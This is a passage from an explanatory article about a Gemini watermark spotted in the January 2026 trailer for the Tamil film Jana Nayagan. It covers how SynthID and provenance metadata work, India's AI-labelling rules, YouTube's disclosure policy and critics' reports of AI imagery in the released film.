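On Sunday 4 January, Sharma and Kantipur noted that the makers had not responded. Deccan Herald later wrote that they had "quickly addressed the issue", but this referred to the removal of the logo. KVN did not say who made the shot, with what software, or whether it was meant to be temporary.

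No later explanation is known from KVN, Vinoth, the film's editor Pradeep E. Ragav, an effects company or Google. Several users had blamed "the editor", and Deccan Chronicle wrote that the trailer editor had apparently forgotten to remove the mark. Neither the users nor the newspaper named this person, who may not have been Ragav.

Vinoth and the producer had opportunities to explain the watermark when the film came out in July. Shortly before the release, Vinoth discussed the censors' cuts and the online leak of the film at a press meeting, according to the Chennai newspaper News Today. His interview with the Tamil magazine Kumudam (2026) covered the remake controversy, the casting and the difficulty of building 48 sets. He also spoke to the Press Trust of India about bringing political themes to a mass audience (ThePrint, *Vijay's stardom brings sensitive politics to masses*, 2026). The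 producer's interview with Ali covered the leak and the certification dispute. One of them may have made a passing remark about the shot that nobody reported.

KVN's silence does not show that AI made the shot. Two days after the trailer came out, the company was trying to save the film's release date, and any answer about the watermark would have kept the story in the news for another day. It had reason to keep quiet whether it had used Gemini for the whole image or only to touch up real footage.

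## What the Gemini watermark shows about the shot

### Which images carried the star

In January 2026, Gemini put its star on only some images, under a rule dating from November 2025, when Google released an image model named Nano Banana Pro. According to Google's *Introducing Nano Banana Pro*, the star went on images made with the free version of Gemini or the AI Pro subscription. Images from the top subscription, AI Ultra, had no star because Google thought professionals needed "a clean visual canvas". Images from AI Studio, a Google tool for software developers, were not supposed to have one either. On every plan, the images also carried SynthID, an invisible watermark in the pixels.

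Google marked video differently. In May 2025 it began adding a visible mark to videos from its Veo model, except those that Ultra subscribers made in Flow, its film-making tool (Google's *We’re bringing Veo 3 to more countries, and to more users* (2025)). That mark was the word "Veo". Çıtak (2025), in *Veo 3’s image-to-video power comes to Gemini subscribers*, reported that it also appeared on videos the Gemini app made from a user's photo. In March 2026, two months after the trailer, PiunikaWeb (2026) was still covering complaints about a Veo watermark. So when the trailer came out, the visible marks were probably these:

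| Plan | Still images | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Star | Not offered in the Gemini app |
| AI Pro | Star | "Veo" |
| AI Ultra | No visible mark | No visible mark in Flow, "Veo" elsewhere |

The star in the trailer therefore suggests that somebody without an Ultra plan made or edited a still picture in Gemini and then used it in a shot. Viewers who joked that the production had not paid for premium Gemini were nearly right, but Pro subscribers also pay and still got the star.

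Google's system did not always follow these rules. A user on Google's developer forum said that AI Studio did add the star for people without a paid account there. PiunikaWeb reported that some Ultra subscribers' videos had a visible mark, apparently because Google's system had failed to recognise their plan. That problem began after Google started merging its creative tools in February 2026, so it can't explain the trailer, but it is a reason not to infer too much about the account from the star.

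Storyboard18 said that watermarks typically belong to "trial or testing modes" and that users are meant to remove them before release. This is true of some software but was wrong about Gemini. Paying Pro subscribers got the star on finished images, while Google had promised to leave it off in AI Studio, where developers try things out. Google said the star was meant to help people recognise AI images, which works only if it stays on published images. A trial-mode watermark would be a sign that the shot was a draft, but the Gemini star is not, because Gemini put it on both drafts and finished pictures.

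### How SynthID works

SynthID could in principle provide much better evidence than the star, which is easy to draw on a screenshot. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind, the company's AI research laboratory, built the system. It uses two neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples. The encoder adds the watermark, and the decoder looks for it.

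After the image model finishes a picture, the encoder produces a nearly identical copy with slightly altered pixels. The alterations depend on the picture, which makes it harder for a forger to copy the pattern from one image to another. They can also carry a hidden message, such as which company's model made the image. Because the encoder works on any finished picture, Google can use it with every image model it releases.

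The decoder scores an image without access to the original. A score above a chosen threshold counts as a detection. If Google sets the threshold low, the decoder catches more watermarked images but also flags more unwatermarked ones.

Engineers train the two networks together. If x is an image, f(x) is the encoder's watermarked copy and g is the decoder's verdict, training tries to minimise the average of

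ℓ(g(f(x)), +1) + ℓ(g(x), −1)

where ℓ is a penalty for a wrong answer, +1 means "watermarked" and −1 means "not watermarked". The first term penalises the decoder for missing a watermark and the second for seeing one that isn't there. The encoder must also keep the visible difference between the two images below a small limit, d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε. During training the engineers alter the images at random before the decoder sees them, so that it learns to find the pattern in cropped, compressed or recoloured copies. A stronger pattern would survive more of this, but people would start to notice it. DeepMind's team tested its own eyes by looking at marked and unmarked copies side by side, and aimed for a watermark so faint that they picked the right copy only about half the time, as they would by guessing.

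Gowal and colleagues tested how well the watermark survives 30 kinds of alteration, including rotations, colour changes, added noise and overlaid text. They used 10,000 photographs from a standard research collection and SynthID-O, a version that Google offers to partner companies. They set the threshold so that the decoder wrongly flagged 0.1% of unmarked images, on average, under the harshest alterations. The decoder found the watermark in all the unaltered marked images, 99.98% of those altered at random strength, and 99.72% of those altered most harshly. Its worst result was 98.06%, for combinations of harsh alterations. WAM, the strongest rival overall, scored 90.62% at random strength and 83.37% at the harshest.

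These figures are very good, but SynthID's developers produced them by testing single images with a different version from the one in Gemini. For a picture in a trailer, someone may animate it and adjust its colours, an editor exports it as part of a video, and YouTube compresses that video. A viewer may then record it from a screen. The published tests did not cover that sequence. Google acknowledges in its help page *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* that the watermark may become undetectable after many alterations.

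When a score falls close to the threshold, Gowal and colleagues compare it with the scores of images whose status they already know. Suppose they have 9,999 unmarked images, and four of them score at least as high as the suspect image. They add one to both numbers and divide, which gives 5/10,000, so an unmarked image would score that high only about once in 2,000 cases. They then compare the score with those of watermarked images to see whether it is unusually low for one. If the two comparisons are inconclusive, the system can decline to answer. Gemini's checker also sometimes gives an unclear result, for example when a picture has very little detail or the AI edit was very small.

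Even a clear detection would not settle the main question about the trailer, which is whether Gemini generated the shot or only edited filmed footage. Google says a positive result means its AI created or edited "all or part" of the image, so a frame generated entirely by Gemini and a filmed frame with a background changed by Gemini could both test positive. Given its own warning about repeated alterations, Google also goes too far in telling users that a negative result means its AI did not create or edit the file.

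### Checking the trailer

In January, any viewer with a Google account and a good screenshot could have uploaded it to Gemini and asked whether Google's AI had made the image. Two Google executives, Kohli and Richardson (2025), announced this feature in *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* on 20 November 2025, six weeks before the trailer. By then, Google had put its SynthID watermark on more than 20 billion pieces of content. Some journalists also had access to a separate website, introduced in Google's *SynthID Detector*, that highlights where in a file the watermark is.

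However, no news outlet or fact-checker appears to have published a SynthID test of the shot. The press reported only the star and viewers' reactions to it. For comparison, Annie Lab's *False* (2025) examined an eight-second clip in June 2025 in which a motorcyclist falls into a flooded pothole near a television reporter. It noted the Veo logo in the bottom right-hand corner and reported that the clip contained SynthID. Someone could have added the logo as a prank, but faking both marks would have been far harder.

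The result of such a test on the trailer would depend on how the tester chose the frames. At 24 frames a second, the 172-second trailer would have 4,128 frames. If the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of unmarked frames, someone who checked every frame should expect about four false alarms even if the trailer had no SynthID in it. If errors on different frames were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.999^4128, or about 98%. A few positive results from a check of every frame would therefore be very little evidence that the trailer contained SynthID.

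Now suppose the tester picks a single frame beforehand, the one with the star at 23 seconds. The chance of a false alarm on that frame is one in a thousand. If the detection rate is still around 99.7% after editing and compression, a positive result is about a thousand times more likely with the watermark than without it, which would be strong evidence that the frame has one. The star gives the tester a reason to choose that frame before seeing any scores.

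A search of the whole trailer for other AI images would need a stricter threshold. With a false-alarm rate of 0.001% per frame, the expected number of false alarms would fall to about 0.04. Ten positive frames in a row would still be much weaker evidence than ten independent positives, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and a mistake on one will often recur on the next. The 0.1% rate is an assumption that matches the threshold in DeepMind's image tests, and Gemini's check for video may have a different rate.

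### Provenance metadata

A file can also carry a record of the software that created it and the edits that followed. Google and others call these records Content Credentials. In November 2025, Google began attaching them to images that Nano Banana Pro made in the Gemini app, using a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Each company that contributes to a record signs it cryptographically, so a checker can detect tampering.

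For the gun shot, this record could be more informative than SynthID, because an edit history might show whether the person started with a photograph or only a written request. But the record is attached to the file and is not part of the picture, and Gowal and colleagues note that it often gets lost by accident. A trailer editor combines an image with dozens of other shots and exports a new video. The image's record reaches that video only if each program used supports the standard and updates the history. If a program changes the file without updating the history, Google's checker reports the credentials as invalid.

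Uploading the video can also erase the record. An October 2025 audit by Indicator, an online publication, found online platforms "far behind on their promises" to label AI content. A screenshot is a new file without the original's history, and Google advises anyone examining metadata to use the original. Viewers therefore had little chance of checking the trailer this way.

Whoever made the picture may still have the original file, with its record. But the file may never have had a record, because Google's announcement covered only Nano Banana Pro, and people on the free plan went back to the older Nano Banana model once they had used up a small quota.

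### The tools in late 2026

In November 2025 Gemini's checker handled only images. It now handles video as well, and Google says it can identify which segments contain the watermark. It accepts files of up to 90 seconds, so a user would have to check the *Jana Nayagan* trailer in parts. It also reads Content Credentials. In mid-2026 9to5Google reported that Google was adding checks on an image's origin to its search tools Lens, AI Mode and Circle to Search. Some other companies have adopted SynthID, but Gemini's checker recognises only content from Google's own AI, so a negative result does not rule out other image generators.

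The visible star has become less informative. In August 2026 Google let users turn it off for images, video and music, but kept SynthID and the metadata, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Lets You Turn Off Visible Watermarks In Gemini*. Users can't turn the star off in countries that legally require a visible mark. Google says on its help page for Flow that it adds the mark automatically in India, South Korea and Vietnam. A film crew using Flow in Chennai would therefore get the mark on its images and videos, even with an Ultra subscription.

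Marks on images and marks on video also no longer differ. By July 2026 Google's newer video model, Omni, was putting the Gemini logo on its videos, which annoyed the user who posted *Omni cannot be used as a tool for production of any kind* on Google's developer forum. In January the star suggested that the shot came from a still image, but the same star in a trailer today could come from a fully AI-generated video.

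### Four explanations

The screenshots can be treated as genuine. The best evidence is that KVN removed the star from the official trailer, which it had no reason to do if the star was never there. The people whose posts LatestLY reproduced could have copied a fake from each other, but other viewers had recorded the trailer itself.

KVN most likely removed only the watermark, as NDTV's before-and-after screenshots suggest. Deccan Chronicle wrote that the makers had removed the "AI moment", which could mean the whole shot, but NDTV reported that they had removed the logo. KVN may have done this by inserting a clean copy of the same picture, which would still leave the AI image in the trailer.

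The star doesn't show how much of the image came from AI. Gemini may have generated all of it from a written request, or somebody may have given it a frame from the film to alter. Lashari, in *Regression*, the post that began the forum thread about unwanted stars, complained that Google's models added one even when the user supplied an existing picture. Nano Banana Pro could combine up to 14 pictures, keep as many as five people recognisable, change the camera angle and turn day into night. A member of the effects team could have uploaded a frame of an actor in costume and asked for a closer view of the gun. The result would be partly filmed and partly generated, and the two parts would be hard to tell apart.

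In both cases Gemini's image tool would have produced a single still, while a second of film needs 24 frames. Most reports describe somebody loading a gun, which involves movement, so another tool probably had to animate the still. That tool could also have been Gemini's, since in March 2026 Google was offering Pro and Ultra subscribers eight-second videos made from photos they uploaded. Lashari also reported that when Flow turned a still with a star into video, it treated the star as an object in the scene, so it remained and sometimes moved or became distorted. This is one user's experience, but it would explain how a mark for still images got into a moving shot.

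However, a video from the Gemini app should have had the word "Veo" on it, and nobody reported seeing that in the trailer. The person may have animated the picture with another company's software, or made the still on one account and the video on an Ultra account. The picture may also not have been animated at all. If the mark appeared just after the gun-loading, as NDTV reported, the gun-loading may be ordinary footage followed by a brief AI still. Viewers who were angry that the makers had used AI for something as simple as loading a gun would then have been complaining about the wrong shot. This is less likely, though, because most other reports contradict NDTV about when the mark appeared.

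The shot is also unlikely to be real moving footage touched up with Gemini, because the image tool works on one picture at a time. Even a one-second shot would have meant editing 24 frames separately and keeping them consistent. An animated still is more likely, but the public evidence can't show whether that still began as a photograph or who made it. The star identifies only the software, and the user could have been someone at KVN or an effects company, or a freelance trailer editor.

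The last explanation, that the shot was a placeholder, is about why it was in the trailer and fits either way of making it. The star makes this explanation neither more nor less likely. KVN apparently kept the picture, which suggests that no finished shot was ready that Sunday morning. The picture could still have been a placeholder, because a team waiting for the finished shot could have removed the star as the quickest repair.

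## India's rules on labelling AI-made images

When the trailer went online on 3 January 2026, no Indian rule specifically required anyone to tell viewers that a shot was made with AI. The government had published draft labelling rules in October 2025, but the final version didn't take effect until 20 February 2026. YouTube already had its own disclosure rule, which may have covered the shot.

### The October 2025 draft

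India's labelling rules are part of its law on online intermediaries, which are companies such as Google and X that carry other people's content or provide tools for making it. An intermediary is not liable for what its users post as long as it meets certain duties, a protection known as safe harbour. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) added labelling to those duties. The rules therefore bind platforms directly and affect film producers mainly through what platforms ask of them.

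MeitY's draft *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2025* (2025) applied to "synthetically generated information", meaning anything created or altered with a computer so that it "reasonably appears to be authentic or true". The definition did not mention AI. Read literally, it covered a CGI explosion or a stunt with the safety wire edited out.

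Under the draft, a company offering a tool like Gemini had to put a visible mark on every AI-made image, covering at least 10% of its area. For audio, the mark had to be audible during the first 10% of the clip. The company could not let users remove either mark. Large social media platforms had to ask uploaders whether their content was synthetic, check the answer by technical means, and label the content if it was. The draft did not set a size for the platforms' own labels.

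To cover 10% of a high-definition frame of 1920 by 1080 pixels, the mark would need 207,360 of the 2,073,600 pixels. That is a square about 455 pixels across, or 42% of the screen's height. Gemini's small star would have fallen far short, since a star in a square box one-twentieth of the screen's height would cover about 0.14% of the frame.

Film companies and other creative businesses objected that the label could severely disrupt legitimate uses of AI in films, animation and visual effects, according to Telecomlive's *Creative industry flags MeitY's 10% AI label rule as overreach*. They wanted exemptions for work that deceives nobody and for material that businesses supply to each other. They also wanted other forms of disclosure for long works and a pilot before the full rule. The second exemption would matter to effects companies, which send unfinished shots to producers long before an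 audience sees them.

The industry was right that the label was too big, since a square that size would spoil a film's effects shots. But that objection doesn't apply to a line in the credits or under a YouTube video, and the industry had itself proposed other kinds of disclosure. Millennium Post's opinion piece *AI say so* set out the industry's objections and supported labels.

In *Explained* (2025), Rizwan reported that legal and policy experts were concerned the draft could curb legitimate expression online. A platform that risks losing safe harbour has a reason to label or remove too much. However, WITNESS (2025), an international organisation that helps people use video to defend human rights, told the ministry that it appreciated the government's intent.

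The ministry replied that people should know when they are watching something inauthentic, because deepfakes (realistic fakes of real people) cause fraud, misinformation and invasions of privacy. A senior official also argued that the large platforms already had sophisticated detection tools, so the rules only required them to keep doing what they were doing. This argument answers the objection about cost better than the one about speech, because a good detector can show that a clip is synthetic without showing whether it is satire.

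Before the trailer came out, the film industry seemed to have won an exemption from the 10% requirement. On 5 December 2025, *Film, ad industries to get deepfake label rules relief* (Raj, 2025) cited official sources who said the ministry would exempt film and advertising.

### The final rules

MeitY notified the final rules on 10 February 2026. It dropped the 10% figure for everyone, so films no longer needed a special exemption from it. It also narrowed the definition of synthetic content. According to Vikaspedia's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026*, a page on a government information portal, such content must now both appear real and show a person or event in a way that people are likely to find "indistinguishable from a natural person or a real-world event".

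| | October 2025 draft | Final rules, in force 20 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Any information made or altered by computer that reasonably appears authentic | Sound or images that appear real and seem indistinguishable from a real person or event |
| Ordinary editing | No stated exception | Excluded |
| Visible label from the tool | At least 10% of the picture | "Prominent", with no fixed size |
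| Metadata | A permanent identifier, as part of the visible or audible mark | Permanent metadata and a unique identifier, in addition to the label |
| Large platforms | Ask the uploader, check, label | The same |

The ministry listed the exceptions in answers to common questions, reproduced in MeitY's *IT Act & Rules*. Cropping, compression, noise reduction and brightness correction do not make a picture synthetic, and neither do subtitles, translations or blurred faces. Teaching materials that use hypothetical examples are also exempt. Technical changes are exempt only if they do not misrepresent anything, according to ThePrint's *AI-assisted content for educational purpose, clarity exempt from synthetic labelling* (2026).

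Platforms got ten days to comply, which was not long enough. *Govt Grants Social Media Platforms Time to Integrate AI-Labelling Tech* (Outlook Business, 2026) reported that the government then gave them more time to add the labelling technology, but expected them to be able to prove that it worked.

The final rules also cut the time a platform has to remove unlawful content after a court or government order from 36 hours to three. Singh's *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content* (2026) reported that free-speech advocates feared platforms would rely on automated removal and take down parody and political commentary. It described the three-hour limit as a proposal, but the limit had been in force since February. The concern about parody applies more to the trailer's critics than to its makers, because a realistic AI parody of Vijay would show a real person and so fit the definition more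 clearly than an anonymous figure with a shotgun.

### Would the shot need a label?

The rules did not apply when the trailer was uploaded in January. The trailer was still online when they came into force, and it is less clear whether they applied to it from then on. A large platform must get the uploader's declaration before it lets someone "display, upload or publish" content. That suggests a check on new uploads, but YouTube also displays an old video every time someone plays it. MeitY's answers do not cover videos that were already online.

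If KVN uploaded the same trailer today, it would not matter much whether Gemini made the whole picture or changed a frame from the film, because the definition covers images that someone has "modified or altered" as well as those generated from scratch. The exception for routine editing would help KVN only if the change was small, such as a brightness correction, and it is hard to describe a new camera angle or an added gun as a technical correction.

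The rules are hard to apply here because the scene is fiction. If "indistinguishable" refers only to appearance, they cover a generated man whom viewers take for a filmed one, even in a fictional story. One of MeitY's examples, a realistic AI video of a "virtual human" speaking as a real person, supports this reading. The shot with the gun would then probably need a label, since people seem to have identified it as AI from the Gemini star and not from anything odd in the picture.

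But the words can also be read as a test of what viewers believe. People watching an action trailer don't think they are seeing a recording of an actual gunman. Vikaspedia's plain-language summary describes content that may "deceive viewers into believing that it is genuine", which fits a faked news clip much better than a film. However, film audiences do usually believe that a performer stood in front of a camera, which complicates this reading.

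Another part of the rules favours the second reading. Intermediaries must prevent some synthetic content altogether, including fabricated recordings of riots or attacks that never happened. If realistic fiction counted, they might have to block a film's AI-generated riot instead of just labelling it, and the ministry is unlikely to have wanted that. (It also bans synthetic content that helps people prepare weapons, but a shot of someone loading a gun does not do so.)

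The newspaper explainer *What has government laid down on AI labelling?* (2026) said that special effects in films would not need labels, which matches what officials had told Raj. However, neither the definition nor the ministry's list of exceptions mentions films, so the exemption seems to depend on how the ministry reads "indistinguishable". KVN could probably upload the shot without a label under the Indian rules, but no court is known to have decided the point.

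If the shot did count, Google would have most of the duties, because it owns both Gemini and YouTube. Gemini would have to put a prominent label and permanent metadata on the original picture, and it is debatable whether the small star is prominent enough. YouTube would have to ask KVN whether the trailer contained synthetic content, check the answer and add a label. KVN would have to answer truthfully, and YouTube could remove the video or suspend the account over a false answer.

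Whether the rules cover KVN's removal of the star is less clear. They bar intermediaries, the companies that run the tools, from offering functions such as "remove watermark" or "export without metadata". A producer who paints out a star in ordinary editing software is not obviously breaking this rule, although the rule is meant to prevent that result. The ban may explain why Google still adds the visible mark automatically in India when people use Flow.

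### Changes proposed since February

In April 2026 the ministry proposed a stricter labelling rule. Deccan Chronicle's *Govt proposes stricter AI norms* (2026) quoted the new wording, which would replace "prominent visibility" with a "continuous and clearly visible display" of the label "throughout the duration of the content". ThePrint pointed out that a notice in the opening seconds of a video would no longer be enough. The ministry gave people until 7 May to comment.

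It is unclear from the quoted wording whether "the content" of a trailer means the synthetic shot or the whole uploaded video. If it means the shot, the label would be on screen for a second or two, as the star apparently was. If it means the video, one AI shot would put a label on all 172 seconds, and viewers would reasonably assume that the whole trailer was AI-made.

The ministry does not appear to have brought the change into force by early December 2026. In August, an official said the ministry might separately notify another proposal, which would require platforms to follow its advisories and guidelines or risk legal action, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026). That suggests the rest of the package was still pending. In November, the government sent streaming services and news sites an advisory that included AI-generated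 content among nine areas needing more care, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre asks OTT platforms, news sites to time-stamp visuals* (2026).

### The film board and the advertising council

It is unclear whether the CBFC asks producers to declare their use of AI, and no published rule or form is known to require it. The Ministry of Information and Broadcasting consulted on its *Draft Cinematograph (Certification) Rules, 2024* (2024) early that year, but there is no sign that these introduced such a requirement. The board certified the wholly AI-generated *Love You* in April 2025, so using AI does not prevent a film from getting a certificate. A declaration to the board would not necessarily have reached people watching a trailer on YouTube.

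A trailer is also an advertisement for a film. In May 2026 the Advertising Standards Council of India, the industry's self-regulator, published draft guidelines on labelling AI content in advertising, according to Rediff's *AscI Proposes Guidelines For Labelling AI-Generated Ad Content* (2026). Under the draft, whether an advertisement needs a label would depend on the risk to consumers. A gun-loading shot seems low-risk by that standard because it hardly misleads viewers about the film, though a trailer full of generated spectacle that never appears in the film might. By November, *AI disclosure label* (Rijo, 2026) listed India among the places where some advertisements must carry AI labels. It remains uncertain whether film trailers are among those advertisements.

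### YouTube's own rule

Of the rules discussed here, only YouTube's was in force when the trailer appeared. Its *Disclosing use of altered or synthetic content* required uploaders to declare realistic content that made a real person appear to do something they hadn't done, altered footage of a real event or place, or generated "a realistic-looking scene that didn't actually occur". The page had the same three conditions in May 2024 and April 2026, so they almost certainly applied in January.

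Taken literally, the third condition covers the gun shot if Gemini generated it. But it would also cover most realistic visual effects, and YouTube's stated purpose was to stop viewers from being misled about "what actually happened". In YouTube's examples, uploaders did not have to declare a generated backdrop behind a moving car, a standard film trick. They did have to declare a famous car chase altered to include a celebrity who wasn't in the original movie, so a scene was not exempt just because it was fiction. They also had to declare replacing one person's face with another's, the method used to create the younger Vijay in *The Greatest of All Time*. YouTube seems to have written the rule for misleading clips without working out how it applied to feature films.

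The press reports on the watermark do not mention whether KVN made a declaration. If it had, YouTube would have added a label to the video's expanded description, which many people never open, so the label would probably have been harder to notice than the Gemini star left in the trailer.

By October 2026 YouTube had rewritten the page as *Disclosing use of GenAI content*. It now refers specifically to AI and to "photorealistic" content, and no longer includes the examples of the car chase and the replaced face. It keeps the condition about realistic scenes that never occurred and has no exemption for fiction. A label may now appear on the video player. YouTube may add one automatically if a file contains C2PA metadata or its own systems detect AI, whatever the uploader has declared.

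Exporting the edited trailer probably removed the image's metadata, so if the same trailer were uploaded today, YouTube would label it automatically only if its detection systems spotted the image. They might miss a shot that lasts a second or two. If they caught it, KVN could usually remove the label by answering "No" to the question about AI use, unless a YouTube reviewer had applied the label by hand.

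## The film's release in July 2026 and its AI imagery

*Jana Nayagan* opened on 23 July 2026, and several critics described AI-generated images in many parts of it. Unlike the viewers who had complained in January about a single shot in the trailer, the critics had no watermark to point to and judged the images by eye.

### From 9 January to 23 July

The film missed its original date because the producers and the film board were in court over its certificate. The CBFC's examining committee had recommended a UA certificate, which lets children watch with a parent's guidance. The chairperson, Prasoon Joshi, then referred the film to the revising committee after a complaint about its treatment of religion and the armed forces. KVN went to the Madras High Court on 6 January. On 9 January, the planned release day, a judge ordered the board to grant a certificate, but the board appealed and a two-judge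 bench suspended the order. KVN withdrew its case in February and accepted the revising committee's review. The committee was due to watch the film on 9 March but called off the screening because a member fell ill.

A month later, on the evening of Thursday 9 April, clips of the title credits, the hero's introduction and the climax began to appear on social media. By Friday morning pirate sites reportedly had the whole film in high definition, according to The Hollywood Reporter India. ThePrint's *Jana Nayagan makers take legal action over leaked scenes* reported that KVN's lawyer had issued a legal notice saying people had illegally accessed and copied scenes. Police later arrested several people, including a freelance assistant editor. The leak let voters watch Vijay's campaign film illegally two weeks before the state election, while no Indian cinema could show it.

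The board finally passed the film on 9 July with an adults-only A certificate. By then Vijay had been chief minister for two months. There is no evidence that his election got the film its certificate, and the board belongs to the national government, which his party does not run. But his election did change the nature of the release, which The Week's *A star's farewell, a leader's arrival* (2026) described as a political event, with milk poured over images of Vijay, drone light shows and displays of loyalty to his party.

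### What the makers changed

The board required 12 changes, including to references to TVK, images of the jurist B. R. Ambedkar and a scene with the national flag, according to the Tamil newspaper Maalai Malar (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *CM Vijay's Jana Nayagan Clears Censor With 12 Cuts* (2026) added that the board removed a shot of a child being burnt. The board removed only about 20 seconds in total, and most of the other changes muted a line or altered an image.

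The shot of the burning child must have used some effect, since nobody would film that for real, but it is not known whether it was AI, CGI or make-up. The board apparently objected to what the shot showed, and there is no sign that it asked how the shot was made.

The makers also made their own changes to the film for cinemas after the leak, according to Nambiar's *Will Jana Nayagan Theatrical Version Be Different From Its Leaked Version?* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Vijay's Jana Nayagan sees changes after leak* (2026) mentioned added songs and reported that the producer had promised audiences a "new" film. On 14 July the board certified a version with extra footage, and Deccan Chronicle's *One Big Change in Vijay's Jana Nayagan* (2026) reported talk of an altered title card. The new card referred to Vijay as chief minister, according to Hindustan Times' *TVK references, 'Tamil Nadu CM' in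 title card* (2026).

If "new" referred to the footage added in July, it described only 41 seconds of a 183-minute film, which is less than 0.4% of the running time and too short for a complete song. The makers may have added the songs and other new material before the board passed the film on 9 July. They could also have swapped one shot for another of the same length without changing the running time.

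None of these reports mentions the shot of the gun from the trailer or the replacement of any other AI image, so it is unknown whether the shot was ever in the film or whether the makers took it out. Someone with the leaked copy and the released film could compare them shot by shot, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

The delay weakens one defence of the AI imagery. In January a fan could fairly say that the effects team was working to a deadline six days away, but by July the team had had six more months. The makers may still have had good reasons to leave the images unchanged. The film was with the board for most of that time, and they did not know when it would come out. After April they also had less reason to spend money on a film that many people had already seen for free.

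### What the critics saw

Four of seven reviews from Indian, Tamil diaspora and American publications describe AI imagery in the film. Another mentions AI only as a theme of the story, and the other two do not mention AI.

Simon Abrams made by far the longest complaint in his review for the American site RogerEbert.com, where he gave the film zero stars out of four. He wrote that AI animation "assaults viewers" throughout, in short linking scenes as well as big set pieces. His examples include crowds of extras, the backgrounds of the songs, a helicopter, a rocket launcher, lynching victims, starving African children and the flies around a corpse. He also saw "AI-enhanced versions of the main cast members". Abrams called the technology environmentally destructive as well as ugly.

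The other three were briefer, and two of them were less certain. Ramnath (2026), in *‘Jana Nayagan’ review* for Scroll.in, called the film tacky and added in brackets that several scenes "appear to have freely used AI software", but did not identify them. Gopi Selva of Tamil Guardian, a news site for the Tamil diaspora, thought there were "quite a few instances of AI usage", especially in the montages. The News Minute's *Jana Nayagan review* described one AI-generated image, in which M. G. Ramachandran (MGR), the film star who became chief minister, hands Vijay's character a whip.

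Yashaswini Sri's review in The Indian Express also criticised "unfinished" AI-generated visuals, and by 28 July the newspaper had run a separate article headlined "Cheap AI visuals undermine Vijay's Rs 500 crore farewell film". Bollywood Hungama's review of the Hindi version was more positive about the film but criticised the AI-generated scenes in Swasnia, the fictional African country.

By contrast, Kerala Kaumudi's *Jana Nayagan review* (2026) criticized the title card, camerawork, jump cuts and staging of the dances but did not mention AI, though a critic that hostile to the film's look would have had good reason to. The Hollywood Reporter India's *'Jana Nayagan' Movie Review* mentioned AI only in discussing the plot, where a "bizarre army of robots" seemed to be a warning about the technology's future. Variety India's *‘Jana Nayagan’ Review* called the film good-looking and credited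 the cinematographer.

The lack of any mention of AI in some reviews suggests that the images were less obvious, or mattered less, to some experienced viewers than to Abrams. It isn't evidence that the film has no AI in it, because reviews are short and critics had much else to write about, including a villain named Himmler and a star who had just become chief minister.

### Which claims are more convincing

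The scenes in Africa and the montages are the most plausible examples of AI imagery. The starving children Abrams mentioned presumably belong to the same Swasnia scenes that Bollywood Hungama criticised, and his complaint about linking scenes fits Selva's complaint about montages. A production would also be most tempted to use AI in these scenes, because a famine or a civil war in another country is expensive to film, each image is on screen only briefly, and the people in it do not have to look the same in the next scene. The critics may have influenced each other, though, since Abrams wrote that he knew of earlier reviews.

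Ramachandran died in 1987, so the MGR scene must have used old footage, a lookalike or a digital likeness. A digital likeness seems the most natural reading of The News Minute's description, but it could be a living actor whose face effects artists replaced, as in Vijay's previous film. Unlike the trailer's gun shot, the scene also raises a question of consent, because the film-makers had a dead politician hand a symbol of his authority to a living one who was about to stand for election. The News Minute took it as an attempt to anoint Vijay as MGR's heir, and did not mention whether anyone had asked permission.

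Abrams's remark about the cast is harder to assess because he did not name the actors or scenes. Much of the film takes place in flashback, so he may have seen actors the effects team had made younger. Effects specialists disagree about whether that counts as AI, as they did over *The Greatest of All Time*.

His claim that a "legion of AI-generated/composited extras" appears beside Vijay in the songs needs some caution, because filming began in October 2024 with a song that used about 500 background performers. The extras he noticed may have been composited without AI. An effects artist can film a group of real dancers once and paste copies of them into the background, as crews did long before generative AI. The result can look repetitive and artificial, and a viewer who expects AI may well mistake it for AI. Other songs in the film may have used generated crowds.

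The critics disagreed most sharply about the climax, in which soldiers fight androids and robot dogs. Abrams called it an "AI-generated melee" that looked "completely lifeless and unappealing". Selva readily blamed AI for the montages but thought the robots were awfully rendered CGI. Variety India called the battle's visual effects "second to none".

The disagreement is partly a matter of taste. Variety India praised how the battle looked but did not say how the effects team made it, so its praise is compatible with heavy use of AI. Abrams and Selva agreed that the battle looked bad but disagreed about the method. CGI is the more likely explanation for at least the robots, because the same designs have to appear in shot after shot from different angles. This is easy with a three-dimensional model, but the AI tools available in 2025, when the team must have done much of the work, were known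 to do it badly. If the background or crowd behind the CGI robots was AI-generated, Abrams and Selva would both be partly right.

The critics may also have watched slightly different versions of the film, but 20 seconds of cuts and some muted dialogue cannot explain why one critic saw AI everywhere and another did not see it at all. The British release had none of the Indian board's cuts, and it is unclear which version Abrams saw in the United States. He described Vijay's character covering a corpse with an Indian flag, which may be the flag scene that the Indian board altered.

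### Credits and interviews

The film's credits do not settle the matter, because a visual effects credit shows who was responsible but not which tools they used. Knack Studios handled the digital intermediate, the stage at which a colourist adjusts the picture before release.

An effects company could answer most of the critics' questions with a breakdown reel, a video that shows a finished shot and then removes its layers one at a time. Companies often publish these to attract clients. A reel for the battle might show untextured robot models and actors in front of a green screen. No reel or other account from the companies that worked on *Jana Nayagan* has been found.

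The production built several sets in and around Chennai, including a huge one at Payanoor and another at Thiruporur for action scenes. Kaushik Rajaraman, reviewing the film for DT Next, complained that the crew had shot most of it in studios and against green screens. Both can be true, because a set often fills only the part of the frame near the actors. Someone then has to supply the rest, and could use photographs, CGI or generated images.

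Neither Vinoth nor the producer, Venkat K. Narayana, appears to have commented on AI in the finished film, though the press had chances to ask. Shortly before the release, Vinoth answered a question about whether someone had leaked the film on purpose to help Vijay win the election (Hindustan Times, *Was Jana Nayagan leaked 'deliberately' to help Vijay in Tamil Nadu*, 2026). Most of the known interviews with the two men took place before the reviews came out, so the interviewers knew about the trailer's watermark but not about Abrams's list.

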